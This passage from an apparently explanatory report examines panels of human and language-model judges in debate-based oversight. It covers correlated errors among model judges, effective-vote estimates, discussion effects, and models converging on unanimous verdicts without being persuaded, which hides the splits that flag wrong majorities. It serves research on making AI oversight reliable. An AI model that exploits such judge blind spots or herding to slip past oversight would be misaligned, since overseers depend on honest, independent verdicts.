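Real judges also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time on the main set of 1,000 pairs, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on two other sets the best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

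To express the overlap as a number of independent votes, Kohli uses the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. However many similar models one adds, the figure can't rise above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Standard methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

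Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of the sentences. The correct label was the one most of 100 people chose, and those people were deeply divided on some pairs. Still, near-misses seem likely to produce shared errors too, because models that have read the same medical shorthand could all pick the carboxylase.

### Panels of people and panels of models

The best result for panels comes from human participants. Carro and colleagues sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. With votes weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With equal votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Both gains were statistically significant (p = 0.028).

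Most of the 20-point rise is the effect of the debate, since it compares the same groups before and after they read it. The researchers drew the groups from 324 people, who were right about 59% of the time after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time by majority vote, close to the groups' result. Weighting the votes by confidence changed the final result by only two groups out of 72.

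After the debate, the weighted vote was right 86% of the time in groups where most members had started with the true general belief, but only 44% of the time where most had started with the false one. Single judges who started with the false belief were also right 44% of the time, so voting had no visible benefit when most of the group shared that belief.

For model judges, no kind of panel raised accuracy significantly from start to finish. The researchers used three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and told some to hold the true belief and the rest the false one. With three copies and equal votes, accuracy went from 50.5% to 53.8%. These averages are near 50% because half of the panels were designed to have a majority with the false belief. After the debate, panels with a correct majority were right 95% of the time, and the others were right 12% of the time. Panels of seven did no better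 than panels of three.

### Talking before voting

Judges could also discuss the debate before they decide, but this didn't make people more accurate in Carro and colleagues' discussion groups. Accuracy went from 63.0% after the debate to 62.2% after the discussion, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71 on a 100-point scale.

Panels of three copies of the same model may have lost correct answers by talking. Outnumbered judges who held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those who held the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time, though this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Requiring the copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, a significant drop. But the 4% of panels that never agreed were counted as wrong, which could account for much of the drop.

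Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on panels of seven judges drawn from up to five different models, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% on panels of seven copies of one model. On the mixed panels, outnumbered judges gave in to the majority less often when they were right (11.1%) than when they were wrong (27.8%). It isn't clear that the variety of models caused the difference, because the mixed judges also had different demographic personas and followed the instruction to hold a false belief less faithfully. Discussion may have only reminded them of facts they already knew, which wouldn't help if none of them could tell a near-miss from the right answer. The study didn't test voting by mixed panels.

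Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, found that using different models as judges doesn't prevent them from conforming. Seven models from seven companies judged whether programs were correct. Each then saw the other six verdicts, with short extracts of their reasoning, and judged again. On the 291 programs for which every model gave a readable verdict throughout, unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while accuracy barely changed, from 91.8% to 92.4%. Most of the unreadable answers came from one model, and without that model unanimity rose from 55.4% to 95.3%. The excluded programs were more disputed than the rest, so these figures describe the easier cases.

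Persuasion explains little of the increase in agreement. Asking the models to reconsider, without showing them any other verdicts, produced about 80% of it. Showing them the real verdicts without the reasons produced about 92%. When the models were shown random verdicts, 90% of their verdict changes were still towards the majority shown.

The loss of disagreement matters because a split vote had been a sign that the majority might be wrong. Before the models saw each other's verdicts, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and the vote was split on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22 programs, and the vote was unanimous on all of them. Shu also tried replacing one judge's vote with the result of running a few tests on the program. This corrected two decisions before the discussion and changed none afterwards. The number of decisions that one vote could change fell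 from ten to two after the first round and to none after the second.

In the warfarin debate, a four-to-three vote would give the experimenter a reason to look up the epoxide measurement, so it makes sense to collect the votes before the judges talk. A protocol could also accept a verdict only if the first vote is unanimous and leave every other debate undecided. With five independent judges and the accuracies used above, this rule would decide about 35% of the debates with ordinary distractors, almost all of them correctly. It would decide only 7% of the near-misses, and nearly three quarters of those verdicts would be wrong.
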